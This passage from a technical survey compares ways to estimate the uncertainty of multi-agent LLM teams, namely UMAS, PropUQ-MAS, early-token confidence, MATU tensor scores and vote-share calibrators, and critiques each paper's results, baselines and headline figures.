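In one of Li and colleagues' own cases, three agents calculated how many bond transactions would maximise interest. The third agent first gave a wrong answer with a log-probability of −59.67, then switched to the right one in a message with −182.83. Its peers had −144.25 and −262.37, so its trust weight was 0.11 and its updated confidence was −73.69, a figure that mostly reflects the answer it had abandoned. The peer at −262.37 ranked as the least credible of the three, but it was the only agent that had been right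 from the start.

Early messages also have more influence than a plain mean over rounds would imply, because each updated confidence carries over part of the previous one. If every trust weight were 0.5, the first round of a three-round debate would have 58% of the total weight, the second 25% and the third 17%. UMAS would then mainly measure how confident the agents were before they read one another's messages.

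### The whole run compared with the final text

Li and colleagues tested UMAS on the three-agent debate described earlier and on DyLAN, where a ranking step drops the less useful of four agents. They used about 200 questions from each of five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA, AQUA-RAT (algebra word problems), GSM-Hard (GSM8K with much larger numbers) and MBPP (short Python programs). They compared UMAS with twelve baseline scores, all designed for single models, which used only the team's final text. The main tests used Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o mini, and an appendix adds results for Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows mean AUROC over the ten combinations of framework and benchmark.

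| Score | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of full final texts | 0.489 | 0.498 | 0.477 |
| Semantic entropy of extracted answers | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.560 |
| Perplexity of the final text | 0.585 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| MSP of the final text | 0.627 | 0.615 | 0.680 |
| Best of the twelve final-text scores | 0.630 | 0.649 | 0.689 |
| Plain average of MSP over the run | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.731 |
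| UMAS | 0.749 | 0.740 | 0.758 |

Semantic entropy did no better than chance on the full texts, probably because its entailment model handles long messages badly. The other scores were also weak, perhaps partly because the debate ends with an extra call that reads the three agents' last answers and writes the final one. As in a hand-off, this call can relay a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

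The final text's MSP can come close to UMAS, though. In Qwen3.5-9B's debates, MSP had a mean AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.782 for UMAS. The gap was much wider in the same model's DyLAN runs, where MSP scored 0.613 and UMAS 0.733.

Plain averaging, without the trust weights, accounts for 7.3 of the 11.9 points that UMAS gains over the best final-text score with Llama, and 6.6 of the 9.2 points with GPT-4o mini. Li and colleagues also recomputed seven final-text scores by averaging over the run. This raised each score's mean AUROC across the 20 combinations of two models, two frameworks and five benchmarks by between 1 and 12 points.

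The paper's headline result is an average gain of 10.54 points over "the best-performing baseline in each setting", but this figure is the average of the two models' gaps to the baseline with the best overall mean. The average gain over the best baseline in each of the 20 cells is about 6.5 points. This comparison is somewhat harsh, since the highest of twelve scores on 200 questions partly reflects luck.

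UMAS loses to the best baseline in three cells:

| Cell | UMAS | Best final-text score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, debate, MMLU-Pro | 0.744 | 0.776 |
| Llama, DyLAN, MBPP | 0.570 | 0.586 |
| GPT-4o mini, DyLAN, MedMCQA | 0.723 | 0.727 |

With 200 questions, one AUROC has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so these losses are weak evidence on their own, as are the five cells where UMAS leads by less than two points. On MBPP, no score reached an AUROC of 0.65 with any of the three models, so scores computed from the final text or the whole run don't predict faulty code well.

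### Message length, calibration and richer baselines

MSP grows with every token, so UMAS might be measuring how much the agents wrote. Wrong answers evidently tended to come with longer texts, since token count alone had a mean AUROC of 0.663, higher than any final-text score.

To control for this, Li and colleagues sorted the questions in each cell into four groups by length and computed AUROC within each group. UMAS fell from 0.745 to 0.693, and plain averaging from 0.709 to 0.669. UMAS's lead over the best final-text score shrank from about 12 points to 8, so length may explain about a third of it. The control isn't complete, because token count still had an AUROC of 0.560 within the groups. But two further checks suggest that length is only part of the explanation. Adding UMAS to a logistic regression on length raised AUROC by 5.6 points, and the gain was significant in 14 of the 20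 cells. A version of UMAS that uses log-probability per token, which removes the direct effect of length, still reached 0.700.

There is less evidence on calibration. In Llama debates on four benchmarks, the mean ECE was 0.088 for UMAS, 0.109 for plain averaging and 0.157 for the best baseline. On AQUA-RAT, the MSP of the final text had a lower ECE than UMAS (0.030 against 0.055). Li and colleagues don't state how they converted numbers such as −73.69 to probabilities, and a different conversion could change the ranking.

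They also gave sampling-based scores access to the whole record. The strongest of these, a version of SentSAR that compares extracted answers, averaged 0.698 in Llama debates on four benchmarks, compared with 0.749 for UMAS. On MMLU-Pro, the two scored almost the same, 0.803 and 0.809. The sampling-based scores require several samples of every message, while UMAS requires only arithmetic on probabilities the run has already produced.

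### Does the peers' confidence matter?

Adding trust weights to the plain average gains 4.6 points with Llama and 2.5 with GPT-4o mini. One of the paper's robustness checks suggests that something other than the comparison with peers may explain these gains.

Li and colleagues tried several replacements for the function $\sigma$. One of them, softmax, makes the numbers for an agent's peers add up to 1. Each agent in a three-agent debate has two peers, so these numbers always average 0.5. The trust weight is then also 0.5, however confident the peers are, so the softmax version tests the update without any information about peers. The table shows mean AUROC in debates on the four benchmarks other than GSM-Hard.

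| Version | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.737 | 0.707 |
| Trust weight from peers (standard UMAS) | 0.749 | 0.728 |
| Trust weight fixed at 0.5 (softmax) | 0.753 | 0.730 |

The fixed weight did at least as well. In these debates, the gain seems to come from carrying early confidence into later rounds, and the peers' relative confidence adds nothing detectable. The check is imperfect, however, because the code may not follow the published formulas exactly. Min–max scaling, another replacement, should also fix the weight at 0.5 with two peers, yet its results differ from softmax's by up to 0.7 points. In DyLAN, where agents can have three peers, standard UMAS scored about one point higher than the softmax version.

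The choice of average makes little difference. In GPT-4o mini debates, scoring a run by its most uncertain node alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.728, the same as averaging over all nodes. Using only the last round lowered AUROC from 0.745 to 0.727 across the 20 cells. Li and colleagues suggest that a team that had to correct itself is more likely to be wrong than one that was right from the start, so the early messages are worth keeping.

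### Choosing one of five runs

A system can also use the score to choose among complete runs. Li and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini teams five times on each question and kept the answer from the run with the lowest uncertainty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Team and benchmark | One run | Chosen by plain average | Chosen by UMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, MMLU-Pro | 70.0 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
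| DyLAN, MMLU-Pro | 71.0 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| Debate, AQUA-RAT | 83.7 | 94.8 | 96.3 |
| DyLAN, AQUA-RAT | 83.2 | 92.2 | 93.7 |

Choosing a run by a poor score can be less accurate than taking the first answer. Choosing DyLAN runs by the perplexity of the final text lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 71% to 66%. The gains from UMAS are large, especially on AQUA-RAT, but UMAS chooses among five runs and the baseline is a single run. The paper doesn't report a plurality vote over the final answers of the same five runs, which would need no token probabilities, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the score.

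### PropUQ-MAS: passing risk from message to message

UMAS measures confidence but does not specify how confidence relates to the probability of an error. PropUQ-MAS models that probability directly. For each node $v$ of the execution graph, $u_v$ is the probability that the node's agent makes a mistake of its own, and $r_v$ is the total probability that its output is wrong. The parents of $v$ are the nodes whose outputs the agent read. For each parent $p$, the acceptance $\alpha_{pv}$ is the probability that the agent accepts $p$'s output when it is wrong.

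An output is right only if the agent makes no mistake of its own and takes over none from its parents. Each parent passes on an error with probability $\alpha_{pv}r_p$, so

$$r_v=1-(1-u_v)\prod_{p}\bigl(1-\alpha_{pv}\,r_p\bigr)$$

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors from different parents are independent of one another and that the agent's own mistakes are independent of the errors it inherits. A node without parents has $r_v=u_v$. The formula needs only the parents' risks, so a monitor can compute $r_v$ as soon as each message appears.

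In practice, nobody knows $\alpha_{pv}$ while the team is running, so Liu and colleagues ask each agent to state, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much its message relied on each message it read. For $u_v$ they use either stated confidence or MSP. They don't say how they put MSP on a scale from 0 to 1, which matters because the probability of any long text is close to zero.

In the earlier triage example, the researcher was 55% sure that the pain began eight hours ago but reported it as a fact, and the writer's own score was only 0.03. The rule can recover the true risk. Suppose the monitor records a risk of 0.45 for the researcher and uses the writer's score as its own risk, the planner adds no mistakes, and the planner and writer fully accept what they read. The total risk is then 0.45 after the planner and $1-0.97\times0.55$, or 0.47, after the writer, which matches the true risk. This works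 only if the researcher tells the monitor about the doubt it left out of its message.

Liu and colleagues give a similar case from GSM8K. In the problem, one third of 36 sunbathing penguins swim away and "another one-third" go into a cave. The planner correctly concluded that 12 remain. The critic suggested that "another one-third" might mean a third of the 24 penguins still there, which would leave 16, but rated its own output as probably wrong. The refiner and the solver adopted the suggestion anyway.

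| Agent | Own risk | Acceptance of the previous message | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.15 | – | 0.15 |
| Critic | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Refiner | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Solver | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Judged by its own risk, the solver's wrong answer looks safe. The total risk keeps the critic's doubt, which the later agents ignored.

### Why agreement never lowers the risk

Suppose an agent's own risk is 0.1 and it reads one parent with a risk of 0.2. If its acceptance of the parent's message is 0.8, its total risk is 0.24. If it mostly rejects the message, with an acceptance of 0.2, the total is 0.14. With three such parents and an acceptance of 0.8 for each, the total is 0.47.

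The third result is the same whether the parents contradict one another or all reached the same answer independently. When three independent agents that are each right 80% of the time agree on a yes/no question, they are right 98.5% of the time. An agent that follows them still gets a risk of 0.47, because parents can add risk but not remove it. A careful critic can bring the total below the parents' risk, but not below the critic's own risk.

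The first independence assumption also leads to double counting. For four agents in a line, each reading all the earlier ones, with an own risk of 0.1 and an acceptance of 0.8, the formula gives the last agent a risk of 0.45. But every error in this model begins as some agent's own mistake, so the last agent's risk can't exceed the chance that at least one of the four makes a mistake, which is $1-0.9^4$, or 0.34. The formula exceeds this limit because the first agent's mistake can reach the last agent by several routes, and the formula treats each route as a separate risk. The results may still rank answers usefully, but a triage tool should use them as probabilities only after they have been fitted to marked answers.

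### Results for three topologies

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on the sequential and hierarchical teams described earlier, and on a decentralised team of four agents without roles. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MedQA and MBPP-Plus, which adds stricter tests to MBPP. The table shows mean AUROC for the final answer over the three benchmarks and three models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B).

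| Topology | MSP of the final text | MSP with propagation | Stated confidence of the final agent | Stated confidence with propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.611 | 0.663 | 0.559 | 0.648 |
| Hierarchical | 0.617 | 0.660 | 0.598 | 0.655 |
| Decentralised | 0.673 | 0.711 | 0.602 | 0.656 |

Propagation raised AUROC in 52 of the 54 comparisons behind these averages. The other two, both with MSP in hierarchical teams on GSM8K, fell from 0.564 to 0.541 with Qwen3-4B and from 0.535 to 0.498 with Gemma. For a fourth model, Qwen3-14B, AUROC fell in three of 18 comparisons. In the sequential team, AUROC with MSP fell from 0.715 to 0.677 on GSM8K and from 0.690 to 0.655 on MBPP-Plus. In the hierarchical team, AUROC with stated confidence fell from 0.681 to 0.664 on MedQA. The local scores were already fairly good in all three cases, and upstream information may have diluted them.

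The paper's headline figures are relative gains of 6.10% in AUROC and 47.58% in PRR, the prediction rejection ratio. Both are averages over the second, third and fourth agents in the decentralised teams. When the original PRR is near zero, even a modest improvement is a large relative gain. With Qwen3-8B and stated confidence, PRR rose from 0.045 to 0.209 on GSM8K, a gain of 361%, and from 0.049 to 0.135 on MBPP-Plus, a gain of 177%. Without these two of the 18 comparisons, the average relative gain in PRR is about 20%. Mean PRR over all 18 rose from 0.28 to 0.34.

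As with UMAS, the simplest part of the method produces most of the improvement. With Qwen3-8B and stated confidence, the final agent's own score had a mean AUROC of 0.565 over the nine combinations of topology and benchmark. Propagation with every acceptance set to 1 raised the mean to 0.653, and using the agents' stated acceptance instead raised it to 0.664.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that stated acceptance measures something real. Among messages with a wrong parent, the share that repeated the parent's error rose from 5% in the lowest band of stated acceptance to 97% in the highest. This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because an agent that makes the same mistake independently will also produce a message that matches the parent's, and may report that it relied on the parent.

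The rule also worked for messages that aren't answers. For 300 MedQA questions, GPT-5.5 judged whether critics and refiners had made a serious medical or reasoning error, and people agreed with its judgement in 92% of 50 sampled cases. Propagation raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.752 to 0.787 for critics and from 0.671 to 0.789 for refiners. A monitor could therefore flag a doubtful refinement before the solver uses it.

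On MedQA, with Qwen3-8B in the sequential team, MSP with propagation had an AUROC of 0.842. The MSP of the final text had an AUROC of 0.754, compared with 0.718 for a tensor-based score that compares repeated runs and 0.650 for UProp. Liu and colleagues wrote their own versions of UProp and the tensor-based score because no official code was available.

### What the two rules assume about other agents

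In UMAS, a peer's confidence affects how quickly another agent's confidence changes, and the peer's log-probability enters the score separately through the mean, whereas in PropUQ-MAS, the peer's risk becomes part of the risk of every agent that relies on it. Adding a low-confidence peer can therefore leave the UMAS mean almost unchanged in a large team, but it always raises the propagated risk of an agent that accepts the peer's message.

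UMAS also assumes that agents answer the same question more than once. In a sequential team where each agent speaks only once, the agents have no earlier confidence to update, so UMAS reduces to the plain average. Li and colleagues also say that the rule suits cooperative peers but not critics. PropUQ-MAS can handle different roles if one can define what makes a plan or critique wrong.

Neither formula measures whether the agents' answers agree. Suppose two debates have identical log-probabilities, but the agents all answer "stay" in one and give three different answers in the other. UMAS gives both debates the same score. PropUQ-MAS does too, unless the agents report different levels of acceptance in the two debates. Vote share would distinguish the debates with almost no extra computation, yet neither paper uses it as a baseline. Their results show that scores computed from the record improve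 on scores computed from the final text, but not how much the record adds to a vote count.

Both methods fail when every agent confidently holds the same misconception. All the log-probabilities are high and all the stated risks are low, so the score for the run makes the wrong answer look reliable, just as the score for the final text does.

### The first few tokens of a message

UMAS and PropUQ-MAS reduce each message to one number. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) examines which part of a message has the most informative token probabilities. In its system, released in June, GPT-4o mini plays both an Advocate, who argues for the strengths of a school essay, and a Skeptic, who argues for its weaknesses. GPT-5-mini then rates each argument on how well it follows instructions, justifies its claims and cites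 the essay. It also flags critical failures such as invented evidence.

The researchers computed statistics such as the mean, range and slope of the log-probabilities over different stretches of each argument, including its first 3, 5 or 10 tokens. The table shows the best statistic for each role in two sets of essays, with its correlation with the total rating and its AUROC for detecting critical failures.

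| Essays | Role | Best correlation with quality | Best AUROC for critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | Advocate | 0.38 (median of the whole argument) | 0.85 (maximum of the first 3 tokens) |
| Set 7 | Skeptic | 0.21 (range of the first 3 tokens) | 0.64 (mean of the first 3 tokens) |
| Set 8 | Advocate | 0.32 (range of the first 3 tokens) | 0.76 (median of the first 5 tokens) |
| Set 8 | Skeptic | 0.20 (range of the first 3 tokens) | 0.63 (median of the first 5 tokens) |

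Keramati and colleagues call early tokens "consistently the strongest predictor" in their abstract, but for the Advocate in Set 7, statistics of the whole argument best predicted all four quality ratings. They attribute the predictive value of early tokens to their log-probabilities, which differ most between arguments in the first few tokens and are similar after that.

The weaker results for the Skeptic fit the earlier point that a critic's confidence means something different. The Advocate typically overstated weak evidence, which it could do to any degree. The Skeptic mostly failed by commenting on the placeholders that replace names in the essays, despite instructions to ignore them. It either made this mistake or didn't, and it could do so without using any unlikely words.

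These correlations are with another model's ratings, so they don't establish that early tokens predict correct answers. The judge model also gave 93% of the arguments the top score for evidence, which leaves little variation to predict. Because the researchers chose the best of dozens of statistics on the same data, the correlations would probably be lower on new essays.

The direction of the relationship is a further reason for caution, because it is the opposite of what one would expect if a confident opening were a good sign. In the detailed results, higher log-probabilities in the first few tokens went with more critical failures, and a wider range among the first three tokens went with better ratings. A fluent stock opening may take little account of the essay, although Keramati and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Anyone who wants to use early tokens to stop a weak argument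 before it reaches other agents would first have to check, for each role and task, whether confident openings go with better or worse output.

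## Scores computed from repeated runs

The record of one run shows how a team reached its answer, but not whether it would reach the same answer again. Running the whole team several times on the same question shows how much the answers and the steps leading to them vary, but takes far more compute than scoring a single run.

### Comparing the final answers

The simplest score uses only each run's final answer. If the triage tool answers "stay" in eight of ten runs and "go home" in two, the semantic entropy across runs is 0.50. The idea comes from work on single models. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) found that the share of sampled solutions that gave the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and proposed using that share as an uncertainty estimate.

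Whole conversations are harder to compare in this way because they can be too long for entailment models. Chen and colleagues tried both final answers and whole conversations with a score that links texts that entail each other and roughly estimates how many distinct meanings they contain. Using whole conversations instead of final answers lowered AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of framework, benchmark and model.

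### How MATU compares whole conversations

Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the entailment model with a numerical comparison called MATU (Multi-Agent Tensor Uncertainty), which Chen and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. It needs only text, and works in four steps:

1. Run the team ten times on the same question and record every message and tool result.
2. Turn each one into an embedding, with 256 numbers by default.
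3. For each agent in each run, stack the embeddings into a table with one row per step. The tables differ in length because runs do, so together they form a "ragged tensor".
4. Approximate all the tables with a small number of shared patterns, and measure what the approximation misses.

The approximation is called PARAFAC2. If $E_{jk}$ is the table for agent $k$ in run $j$, and $R$ is the number of patterns (the rank), then in its standard form

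$$E_{jk}\approx U_{jk}\,S_{jk}\,V^{\top}$$

The matrix $V$ holds $R$ directions in the embedding space and is the same for every table. $S_{jk}$ gives the strength of each direction in one table, and $U_{jk}$ spreads it over the steps. The tables can have different lengths, but $U_{jk}^{\top}U_{jk}$ must be the same for all of them. MATU fits this approximation for each rank from 1 up to a maximum and adds up the errors:

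$$U=\sum_{R=1}^{R_{\max}}\lVert\mathcal X-\hat{\mathcal X}_R\rVert$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the full set of tables and $\hat{\mathcal X}_R$ its approximation at rank $R$. Runs that follow similar reasoning share a few patterns, so the error falls quickly as the rank rises.

Suppose a triage agent runs three times and takes two steps each time. It always checks the heart tracing first. It then orders a second blood test in the first two runs and sends the patient home in the third. Let each step's message be a vector of length 1, with different messages at right angles to one another. The six messages then have a total squared length of 6. The best fit with one pattern recovers the three heart tracing checks but none of the second steps. A second pattern recovers the two blood tests, and a third recovers the discharge.

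| Three runs with the same first step | Squared error at rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take the same second step | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One takes a different second step | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All take different second steps | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The score rises as the runs diverge, but it doesn't depend on the order of an agent's messages. Reordering the rows of a table reorders the rows of $U_{jk}$ and leaves $U_{jk}^{\top}U_{jk}$ unchanged, so the fit is equally good. This flexibility is useful because a pattern may appear early in one run and late in another. TensorLy's *Demonstration of PARAFAC2*, from the software library that MATU's code uses, fits artificial data in which a pattern shifts position from slice to slice. However, MATU also scores a team as perfectly consistent if it carries out the same steps in a different order in every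 run.

### Do longer runs score as more uncertain?

The published formula computes the error as a sum over all messages, without correcting for how many there are. If every agent wrote each message twice, the squared error would double, even though the runs would be no less consistent.

The released software uses a different formula. It adds up $1-\mathrm{fit}_R$ for ranks 1 to 50, according to the *MATU* page on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Fit usually means the share of the data's squared length that the approximation explains. Under that definition, $1-\mathrm{fit}_R$ is a relative error, and repeating every message would leave the score unchanged.

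The number of different steps still matters. Suppose every run is identical and consists of $T$ unrelated steps. Rank $R$ explains a share $R/T$ of the data, so the score is

$$\sum_{R=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac RT\right)=\frac{T-1}{2}$$

A team that always takes the same two steps scores 0.5, and one that always takes the same six scores 2.5. This difference should be smaller in practice because real messages about one problem resemble one another, but dividing by the size of the data doesn't remove it.

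Tests with a single run also suggest that MATU measures more than variation between runs. *Sequential Probabilistic Uncertainty Estimation for Parallel Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to one run of a debate or DyLAN team. MATU's mean AUROC was still 0.61 with Qwen3-4B and 0.62 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.74 and 0.77 for the paper's own single-run score. Some of this performance may come from disagreement between agents within the run, and some from harder questions needing more steps. Chen and colleagues don't compare MATU with a count of steps or tokens, so it's unclear how much of its success comes from the length of the runs.

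### Results on three frameworks

Chen and colleagues tested MATU on three frameworks. In CAMEL, one agent plays a user, another plays an assistant, and they take turns. In AutoGen, a central agent assigns tasks to the others, and AnyMac chooses the next agent as the work proceeds. The main benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), MoreHopQA (questions that need several facts) and MMLU without its mathematics subjects. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.9, and GPT-5 judged whether their answers were correct.

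The table gives MATU's AUROC, then the highest AUROC among the other scores. The other scores were P(True), the two entailment scores, and two versions of SAUP, the single-agent method from the previous section. SAUP needs token probabilities, so the GPT-4o results don't include it.

| Framework and benchmark | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, MATH | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.74 / 0.56 |
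| CAMEL, MoreHopQA | 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| CAMEL, MMLU | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| AutoGen, MATH | 0.66 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.63 |
| AutoGen, MoreHopQA | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.55 |
| AutoGen, MMLU | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| AnyMac, MATH | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.66 |
| AnyMac, MoreHopQA | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.65 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.62 |
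| AnyMac, MMLU | 0.59 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.54 |

MATU came first in all 27 combinations, which is unlikely to be luck. Its average lead was 6.6 points on CAMEL, 4.7 on AutoGen and 2.7 on AnyMac. The lead was smallest on the framework whose path can vary most, although handling path variation was one of the main reasons for designing the method. In 12 combinations the lead was under three points. Three points is roughly one standard error for an AUROC measured on 400 questions, the size of both samples in the software release. Refitting one of those samples changed MATU's AUROC from 0.709 to 0.721.

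Among the other scores, P(True) was usually the strongest, with the highest AUROC in 16 combinations. On a fourth benchmark, the programming test HumanEval, agents could run their code in a Python interpreter. MATU again ranked answers best, but only with a Llama model.

The low values for GPT-4o may partly reflect a fault in the setup or the marking. When a score ranks answers no better than chance, its AUARC is close to the team's accuracy. For CAMEL on MMLU, P(True) with GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.51 and an AUARC of 0.32, so the teams apparently answered only about a third of the questions correctly. By the same reasoning, the Qwen2.5-7B teams answered about three quarters correctly. It would be surprising for such a small model to beat GPT-4o by so much on general knowledge.

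### Cost and design choices

Chen and colleagues list the extra computation needed for repeated runs among their limitations. Liu and colleagues timed MATU on MedQA with Qwen3-8B. It took 41 seconds per question for a sequential team and 56 for a hierarchical one, compared with 1.1 and 1.5 seconds for the MSP of the final text. Despite the extra time, MATU had a lower AUROC than MSP for both the sequential team, as the previous section reported, and the hierarchical team (0.626 against 0.658). However, Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and one benchmark and one model are too few to show whether the extra time generally improves the scores.

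Chen and colleagues tested variations of the design using CAMEL, MATH and GPT-4o. Decomposing the distances between runs instead of the embeddings lowered AUROC and AUARC. A larger embedding model helped only slightly. Performance rose sharply up to 256 dimensions but little beyond that. None of these tests changed the number of runs, so it's unclear whether three or five would do almost as well as ten.

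The patterns can also help explain a failure. One MATH question asked for the sum of all possible values of three digits, and some runs added up the digits of every solution instead of counting each distinct value once. Chen and colleagues found a pattern whose average strength in the assistant's messages was 1.15 in wrong runs and 0.50 in right ones. They already knew which runs were wrong when they identified it, so the example doesn't show that anyone could have found the mistake without that knowledge.

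### Predicting an error in any run

MATU produces one score for all ten runs of a question, so the score can't be used to distinguish right runs from wrong ones. By default, the software on PyPI counts a question as an error if any of its runs was wrong. If the published results used this rule, the AUROC values measure how well MATU predicts whether the team will fail in at least one of the ten runs.

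This rule makes answer counts a very strong baseline. If a question has one right answer and two runs give different answers, at least one run must be wrong. Let $f$ be the share of questions with an error on which the runs' answers disagree. Merely checking whether all the answers are identical then has an AUROC of

$$f+\tfrac12(1-f)=\frac{1+f}{2}$$

because questions without an error never show disagreement, and unanimous errors tie with them. For AutoGen with Qwen on MMLU, where MATU's AUROC was 0.73, this check would do better if the answers disagreed on more than 46% of the questions with an error. The score that compares final answers by entailment reached 0.71, but an entailment model may treat two long messages as different even when they choose the same option. Chen and colleagues don't report a plain count of extracted answers, so their results don't show that comparing whole conversations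 improves on it.

### Repeated mistakes

If all ten runs of the triage tool misread the onset time and follow the same steps to "go home", the answers agree and a few patterns describe every conversation. Semantic entropy and MATU then both rate the wrong answer as reliable. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), which compares repeated runs of an agent from a shared point in its history, reports that its own measure also can't distinguish consistent failure from consistent success.

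Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem for single models. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. On science questions with Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for wrong answers that varied between samples and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. A result near or below 0.5 follows almost directly from selecting errors that have no spread. The trend with model size is more informative. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If teams behave similarly, consistency scores will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

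Step-by-step reasoning can also make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights and drew eight answers per question. On graduate-level science questions, the probability that two wrong answers from the larger model matched was 0.61 without reasoning and 0.74 with it. This probability rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. When the comparison used only questions on which both modes made at least two errors, nine combinations had enough data, and it rose in all nine. Reasoning also made the models err less often, so the total number of matching errors does not necessarily rise.

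### Harmless variety

Runs can also differ without being unreliable. On one MATH question, all ten CAMEL runs found the right distance between two points, but some were direct, some corrected a mistake along the way and some added long intermediate steps. After Chen and colleagues normalised the scores, the uncertainty was 0.88 with SAUP, 0.35 with the entailment score for whole conversations and 0.05 with MATU. They chose this case to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often MATU gives low scores when the differences are harmless.

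Some differences between runs are more informative than others. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 records from single agents that call tools. Consistency in which tools an agent called, and in what order, predicted success, but variation in the details it passed to those tools did not. MATU may therefore be sensitive to the wrong differences on such tasks, since it embeds those details and ignores changes in order. *GraphACM* (2026) compares runs more selectively. It merges equivalent situations from different runs into one graph node and compares only the actions that the agent takes from the same node, so a detour in one run doesn't misalign the steps after it.

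Question difficulty can produce much of the link between consistency and correctness, because hard questions lead agents both to vary their actions and to make errors. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), single agents followed an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per question, depending on the model, and were right more often on questions where they took at most two sequences than on those where they took four or more. After adjusting for difficulty, consistency had almost no correlation with correctness for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.01), although that model was so often consistent and right that there was little variation to explain. A score that only detects hard questions is still useful for deciding which cases need a doctor, but asking the model for its confidence may detect them with less compute. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), the confidence that single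 agents stated at the final step of long tasks had a mean AUROC of 0.85, and consistency measures generally did worse.

Comparing answers with a different model's may reveal errors that the same team repeats from run to run. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error on a question, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Their questions had free-text answers, which leave more room for different mistakes. On multiple-choice benchmarks, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that two models often chose the same wrong option, so a second model's agreement would be weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

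## Calibrators trained on the communication graph

Repeated runs can't expose a mistake that a team of agents makes every time, but graded answers to earlier questions can show how often the team was wrong when its agents agreed to a similar degree. A calibrator learns from these graded answers to turn signals from a run into a probability that the answer is right. The simplest calibrators use only the vote share. Others also use which agents agreed, who had read whose messages, and which agents tend to fail together.

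### Fitting a curve to the vote share

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the marked answers. It estimates two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and converts a vote share $v$ to

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(av+b)}}$$

Isotonic regression assumes only that the estimate never falls as the vote share rises. Suppose equal numbers of panels had vote shares of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and were right 40%, 55% and 50% of the time. Isotonic regression then gives the last two groups the same estimate, 52.5%. Scaling-binning fits a smooth curve, sorts the curve's outputs into bins, and replaces each output with the average output in its bin.

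Huang and colleagues tested all three on their five topologies and five benchmarks. They split each benchmark's 500 questions into 300 for training, 100 for fitting the curves and 100 for testing. The table shows averages over the benchmarks.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vote share | 0.180 | 0.728 | 0.190 |
| Platt scaling | 0.082 | 0.728 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.077 | 0.717 | 0.149 |
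| Scaling-binning | 0.070 | 0.726 | 0.150 |

The curves remove more than half of the calibration error but don't improve the ranking. Platt scaling keeps the order of the vote shares, so it doesn't change AUROC. The other two methods create ties, which change AUROC slightly.

Vote shares were too low on GSM8K and too high on TruthfulQA, and the fitting reduced the error on both benchmarks. One curve could hardly have corrected errors in opposite directions, so Huang and colleagues evidently fitted a separate curve for each benchmark. A system that receives mixed questions would therefore need a way to identify the type of each question before applying a curve.

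The curve also has to be fitted to data. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied Platt scaling with a fixed coefficient of $\sqrt3$ to an ensemble's average forecasts, which moves a forecast of 0.70 to 0.81. The Brier score worsened from 0.152 to 0.154. The type of curve seems to matter less. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression on one model's answers to mathematics questions, and neither consistently had the lower ECE.

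### Two graphs of the same agents

Huang and colleagues designed CAGE-CAL (Counterfactual Agent-Graph Calibration) to take account of how the agents came to agree. For each question it builds two graphs of the same agents, one from the run with communication and one from a separate run in which they answered alone. Unlike an execution graph, each graph has only one node per agent. A node holds 23 numbers:

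- the average log-probability of the agent's answer, on a fixed scale
- whether the agent gave the winning answer, and where its answer ranked in the vote
- the mean, variance and maximum of the strength of its correlations with other agents
- one divided by the number of agents
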